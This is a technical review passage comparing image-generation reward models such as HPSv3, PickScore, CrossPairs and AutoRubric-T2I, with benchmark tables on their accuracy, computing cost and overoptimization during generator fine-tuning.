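| Training data | Older scorer, same dataset's test (%) | Large VLM, same dataset's test (%) | Older scorer, HPDv3 (%) | Large VLM, HPDv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
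| Pick-a-Pic | 70.5 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 65.5 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| HPD v2 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 65.3 | 66.6 |

When trained on the older datasets, the large VLM was about as accurate as CLIP or BLIP on each dataset's own test, and it never scored above 67% on HPDv3. With the new training data, CLIP reached 63.5% on HPDv3 and the large VLM reached 76.9%. One likely reason the gap is wider on HPDv3 is that disagreement between annotators limits how accurate any model can be on the older tests, while HPDv3's labels combine many votes, so a better model can score higher. HPDv3's test pairs also resemble its training pairs, which favours any model large enough to learn their patterns.

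Specialised training data can matter more than model size. On the spatial test by Tang and colleagues, HPSv3 scored 65.2%, UnifiedReward 60.5% and VQAScore 60.3%. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 60.2% with 7 billion parameters and 76.4% with 72 billion. Tang and colleagues then trained the 7-billion version on 80,000 pairs that differed in spatial relations, using HPSv3's Gaussian scores, and it reached 95.8%. They built the test in much the same way as the training set, so the gain may be smaller on other prompts.

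### HPSv3 for selecting and training

Ma and colleagues used each scorer to choose among four generators and then to refine an image by repeatedly adding noise, regenerating it and keeping the best version. On 100 prompts, people preferred the result chosen with HPSv3 to the one chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. This is good evidence that HPSv3 selects images well, although part of the gain could come from choosing a better generator.

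The evidence for fine-tuning is weaker. In example images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained with DanceGRPO, HPSv3 gave more natural colours and fewer meaningless decorations than HPS v2. But overoptimization still occurs with HPSv3, despite its larger size and newer data. Yang and colleagues trained the stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on HPSv3 and saw saturation and contrast increase until some colours and shapes looked implausible. GPT-5 gave images from 18 points during training an average rating of 7.18 out of 10, slightly below the original generator's 7.29. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps, its HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while its score on their checklist fell by about 14%.

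### Cost

HPSv3 trained on 48 A800 GPUs and went through its data twice, for a total of about 3 million pairs. PickScore trained on 512,000 examples in less than an hour on eight A100s.

Scoring with a VLM also takes more memory and time than scoring with CLIP. At two bytes per parameter, a CLIP-H scorer's weights take about 2 GB and a 7-billion-parameter VLM's about 14 GB. Yang and colleagues measured 16.0 GB of memory and 89 milliseconds per image for HPSv3. UnifiedReward takes about one second for a direct answer and three seconds with a short explanation, though on different hardware. At these speeds, scoring a group of 24 images one at a time would take about 2 seconds with HPSv3, 24 seconds with UnifiedReward's direct answers and 72 seconds with explanations. A VLM can't reuse one prompt vector for the whole group, as CLIP can.

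Reward-gradient fine-tuning needs still more memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that even HPS v2 or PickScore needs 12.4 GB to pass gradients back through 12 small video frames. Policy-gradient methods don't need this memory and can also use written verdicts.

Among the most capable commercial VLMs, GPT-5 reached 89.0% on the spatial test and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 95.1%, but Tang and colleagues considered both too expensive for training that needs constant scoring. To reduce computation, Yang and colleagues' scorer uses the same compressed image format as Stable Diffusion 3.5, so it can score a new image before the generator decodes it into pixels. Scoring takes 54 milliseconds and about as much memory as HPSv3, but it works only when the generator and scorer use the same format.

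## Tests of the newer reward models and the remaining uses of CLIP scorers, 2026

VLM scorers such as HPSv3 should be better than CLIP-style scorers at checking whether an image shows what the prompt describes. In 2026 several teams measured the improvement. HPSv3 was much better at judging positions. However, preference training seemed to weaken skills that VLMs already had, and generators still learned to exploit HPSv3. On images from recent generators, HPSv3 was barely more accurate than PickScore, which some researchers still use as a training reward.

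### Fixed images with different prompts

In November 2026 Su and colleagues tested whether scorers rate the same image higher with a correct description than with an incorrect one. An attractive image raises both scores equally, so its looks can't decide the result. Guessing is right 50% of the time, which makes Winoground easier here than in the test by Lin and colleagues, where a scorer had to get four comparisons right to pass an item.

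| Percentage correct | Winoground | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) | Average of eight visual tests | ImageReward's preference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 68.2 | 57.1 |
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 61.6 |
| HPS v2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 76.5 | 66.8 |
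| UnifiedReward | 75.9 | 74.9 | 59.5 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| VQAScore | 72.9 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 79.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untuned | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 89.4 | 56.6 |

PickScore and HPS v2 averaged below plain CLIP, so preference training had made them worse at this task. HPSv3 did much better overall, but when the incorrect description contained an invented object or attribute, it chose the correct description 79.9% of the time, compared with 89.9% for CLIP and 96.1% for ImageReward.

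Su and colleagues say HPSv3 is built on Qwen2.5-VL and attribute the 12.9-point gap between the two averages to preference training. However, Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, say they used the earlier Qwen2-VL, so some of the gap may come from comparing two generations of VLM.

A controlled experiment by Su and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 VLM on ImageReward's data. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average score on visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. SmolVLM2, another VLM, also lost about seven points on the visual tests.

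The test may still overstate the damage. The ordinary preference loss does not change when a scorer adds the same bonus to every image for a prompt. Such a bonus would distort comparisons between prompts but not between images for the same prompt. On Tang and colleagues' spatial test, which compared images, HPSv3 did better than the untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues first tried to protect the VLM's abilities during ordinary preference training. Training fewer weights preserved slightly more visual understanding but reduced preference accuracy. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models didn't help. Training the VLM's probability of answering "yes", instead of adding a scoring layer, preserved most of the understanding but lowered preference accuracy by about two points.

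Their solution, CrossPairs, changes the training data. Each pair consists of one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(score with correct caption − score with incorrect caption)

Any part of the score that depends only on the image cancels out, so favouring attractive images does not reduce the loss. A model could still take a shortcut by learning which captions sound implausible, such as one that puts a table on top of a cup.

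The team made 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets, for example by swapping the colours of two objects, reversing a spatial relation or changing a count by one. They added these to about 120,000 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's dataset. The Qwen3 model trained on this mixture had the same preference accuracy as before, 66.3%, and its visual average recovered to 85.3%. But accuracy on one spatial test, CVBench's questions about relations between objects, fell from 87.3% before preference training to 78.9% after ordinary training and 74.5% with CrossPairs.

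Most of the visual tests have the same format as CrossPairs, so Su and colleagues also used pairs of generated images from *MJ-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for image judges. People had labelled which image in each pair matched the prompt better. CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy improved even on prompts about actions, which the altered captions had not targeted.

Next, each scorer chose the best of 50 images for every GenEval prompt. The images came from two fast generators:

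| Scorer | GenEval, SD-Turbo (%) | GenEval, FLUX.1 Schnell (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| HPS v2 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| PickScore | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| ImageReward | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| HPSv3 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| Model trained with CrossPairs | 64.5 | 78.1 |

CrossPairs did best on both generators, by more than two points. HPSv3 was only about one point ahead of ImageReward, and plain CLIP did slightly better than HPSv3 on FLUX.1 Schnell. The advantage in selecting images was therefore much smaller than the large advantage on visual questions.

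The effect was larger in fine-tuning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adds noise to finished images and moves the generator's predictions towards high-scoring images and away from low-scoring ones. With the CrossPairs model as the reward, the GenEval score reached 61.5% after 50 rounds. With the version trained only on ordinary preference pairs, the score fell from about 46% at round 10 to about 39% at round 50. The same two scorers had differed only slightly in best-of-n selection, so a weakness that matters little when choosing among existing images can do much more harm when a generator trains on the score.

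These runs used only 10 denoising steps and no classifier-free guidance, which made the original generator's images poor. Liu and colleagues measured the same generator at about 63% on GenEval before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that CrossPairs make a better reward, but not that training with them improves the generator at its normal settings.

### Accuracy on images from recent generators

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is an independent test built from the outputs of recent models. It has 1,000 labeled pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation. Human experts largely agreed on the labels, so disagreement between people can't explain low accuracy.

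Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, ran old and new scorers on the text-to-image pairs:

| Scorer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 52.6 |
| ImageReward | 53.0 |
| HPS v2 | 54.6 |
| PickScore | 57.4 |
| HPSv3 | 59.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, comparing both images | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with AutoRubric-T2I | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparing both images | 70.8 |
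| Gemini 3 Flash with AutoRubric-T2I | 71.4 |

HPSv3 led PickScore by 11 points on HPDv3's test set but by two here, a lead that could be due to chance with 1,000 pairs. The smaller gap is probably a better guide to how the two compare on unfamiliar images, since HPDv3 is HPSv3's own dataset. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose VLM, was 11 points more accurate than HPSv3.

Kao and colleagues also list results on the Pick-a-Pic and HPDv3 test sets, but there the figures for PickScore and HPS v2 are swapped. The figures above are probably not swapped, because *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also found PickScore about four points ahead of HPS v2 on the same benchmark.

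Kao and colleagues' method, AutoRubric-T2I, gives a VLM a list of rules for a good image. As in VisionReward, the score is a weighted sum of the VLM's answers, but the value of each answer is the probability the VLM assigns to "yes".

The rules come from only 256 preference pairs. For each pair, a VLM generates an explanation of why people might have preferred one image and turns it into general rules. Logistic regression fits a weight for each rule, with a penalty that sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. The method then searches for pairs that the remaining rules rank incorrectly and prompts the VLM to identify what the rules missed. The VLM's own weights don't change.

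The rules matter most when the VLM scores one image at a time, as reinforcement learning usually requires. Without them, Qwen3-VL 8B gave so many equal scores that it scored the correct image higher only 26.5% of the time. Counting each tie as half a correct answer raises this to 58.0%, still below the 62.5% it reached with the rules.

### Overoptimization of the newer scorers

Kao and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. One test prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps with HPSv3 as the reward, the generator added a person who was not in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

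TIIF and UniGenBench++, two benchmarks of how well generators follow prompts, gave mixed results:

| Reward | TIIF, short prompts (%) | TIIF, long prompts (%) | UniGenBench++, short prompts (%) | UniGenBench++, long prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
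| Rules learned from Pick-a-Pic | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

Fine-tuning with HPSv3 improved the generator's results on TIIF but worsened them on UniGenBench++. PickScore, which is older and smaller, gave better results than HPSv3 on three of the four scores, and the learned rules of AutoRubric-T2I gave the best results on all four. In a human evaluation with 20 prompts, 30 people chose among images from the original generator and three fine-tuned versions. They picked the AutoRubric-T2I version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

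Yang and colleagues compared two large scorers trained on the same preference data and found overoptimization with both. One was HPSv3, and the other was DiT-Reward, which they built from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. DiT-Reward adds a little noise to the image, because the generator normally works on noisy images, and averages the generator's image vectors at four depths before scoring them. Even when Yang and colleagues trained only the small scoring network, DiT-Reward reached 72.3% on HPDv3's test set, so the generator must already represent much of what people care about in an image.

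They used each scorer to fine-tune a copy of the same generator with Flow-GRPO and a KL penalty. DiT-Reward's average score rose from −0.94 to 5.06, but ratings by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash peaked earlier and then declined. By about step 1,020, faces and objects in the images from both runs had become rigid and turned to face the viewer, invented details had accumulated, and the generators increasingly produced a few styles regardless of the prompt.

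Other faults differed between the runs. HPSv3's images became oversaturated, while DiT-Reward's had muted colours and sometimes unrequested faces. GPT-5 gave the DiT-Reward images an average rating of 7.41 out of 10 during training, slightly above its rating of the original generator, while its rating of the HPSv3 images fell slightly below. The HPSv3 images still followed the prompt slightly better. The shared faults may come from the preference data and the others from the underlying models, but Flow-GRPO could also have caused the shared ones.

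### PickScore in Arena's combined rewards

Arena runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images from two unnamed generators. Its researchers still use PickScore as a training reward, even though they also use much larger models. In June 2026 Ban and colleagues fine-tuned two generators with different rewards and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare their images with those from the original generators. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the PickScore version was chosen 52.2% of the time and the HPSv3 version 32.9%. For FLUX.1 Dev, the figures were 60.8% and 50.7%. Combining PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward gave 38.2% for Stable Diffusion and 51.0% for FLUX, so adding more preference models did not correct their faults.

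The best reward combined PickScore with a checklist of yes/no questions about each prompt, after putting the two scores on the same scale. People also compared versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and preferred the combined version to the original 55.9% of the time, to the PickScore version 56.2% and to the HPSv3 version 63.0%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these results imply that people would choose the PickScore version over the original about 50% of the time and the HPSv3 version over the original about 43%. By this estimate, PickScore alone did not improve the model and HPSv3 made it somewhat worse, though less so than Gemini's judgements suggest.

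Ban and colleagues used PickScore to reward attractive images and a checklist to reward images that followed the prompt. They also tried replacing PickScore with checklist questions about appearance. This took about ten times as much computing, and the resulting generator won only 48.3% of comparisons with the version that used PickScore.

In October, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to FLUX.2 Dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They tried two preference models in turn, PickScore and a new model built on a 27-billion-parameter VLM and trained on about 5 million votes from the leaderboard.

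They combined the preference score with three kinds of check:

- **Requested content:** a checklist asks whether the image contains everything in the prompt.
- **Unrequested additions:** a second checklist looks for extra objects or decoration, but only when the prompt describes the image strictly. It applies to a request for a spaceship "with no background", but not to "cat in red moccasins", which leaves the scene open.
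- **Known exploits:** detectors look for garbled text and for photographic realism in images that should look drawn or painted. If they find either, any positive contribution from the preference score becomes zero.

The last check works as a veto because a generator can learn to collect points for passing a detector. When the team awarded points for passing instead of using a veto, the win rate against the original generator fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with the new preference model and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

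Two VLMs compared the fine-tuned generators with the original on 1,000 prompts:

| Win rate against original FLUX.2 Dev (%) | New model, Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | PickScore, Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | New model, GPT-5.4 as judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| With requested-content check | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
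| With both checklists | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| With checklists and vetoes | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators' LoRA weights | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Gemini favoured the new preference model in every row, while GPT-5.4 favoured PickScore in four of the five, so the new model, though much larger, was not clearly better as part of a combined reward. The checklists made a bigger difference than the choice of preference model. The win rates are somewhat optimistic because the team reported the best of five points in each training run, chosen using the same prompts.

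More votes helped the new model. With both checklists and Gemini as judge, the win rate rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all of them. PickScore, whose training set has 583,747 examples, gave 58.1%.

On the public leaderboard, the method raised FLUX.2 Dev's Elo rating from 1,133 to 1,202. A 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of human votes. The rating reflects the whole method, so it does not show how much either preference model contributed. The gain for a second generator, Ideogram 4, was less certain. Its rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, and the new rating has a margin of error of 13 points.

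### Why researchers still use the older scorers

One reason is that PickScore takes less compute, because it scores each image in a single pass through a much smaller model than a VLM. Each round of Arena's training produced 1,152 images, and the requested-content checklist had about 18 questions per image, so a VLM might have to answer some 21,000 questions per round.

The older scorers also make experiments easier to repeat and compare. PickScore is public, so other researchers can use it with the 1,000 training prompts that Ban and colleagues plan to release. Using those prompts and PickScore, Ban and colleagues reached a win rate of 61.5% with Gemini as judge, close to the 62.6% they got with 10,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO's published PickScore prompts to train and test their generators.

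The older scorers also remain in use because published training recipes include them. DiffusionNFT's recipe combines PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore, and some stages add checks for objects and written text. When Ban and colleagues applied it to FLUX.2 Dev, Gemini rated the result better than the original only 29.0% of the time. A recipe built around older scorers can therefore make a strong recent generator worse, even though PickScore still works well alongside detailed checks of the prompt.
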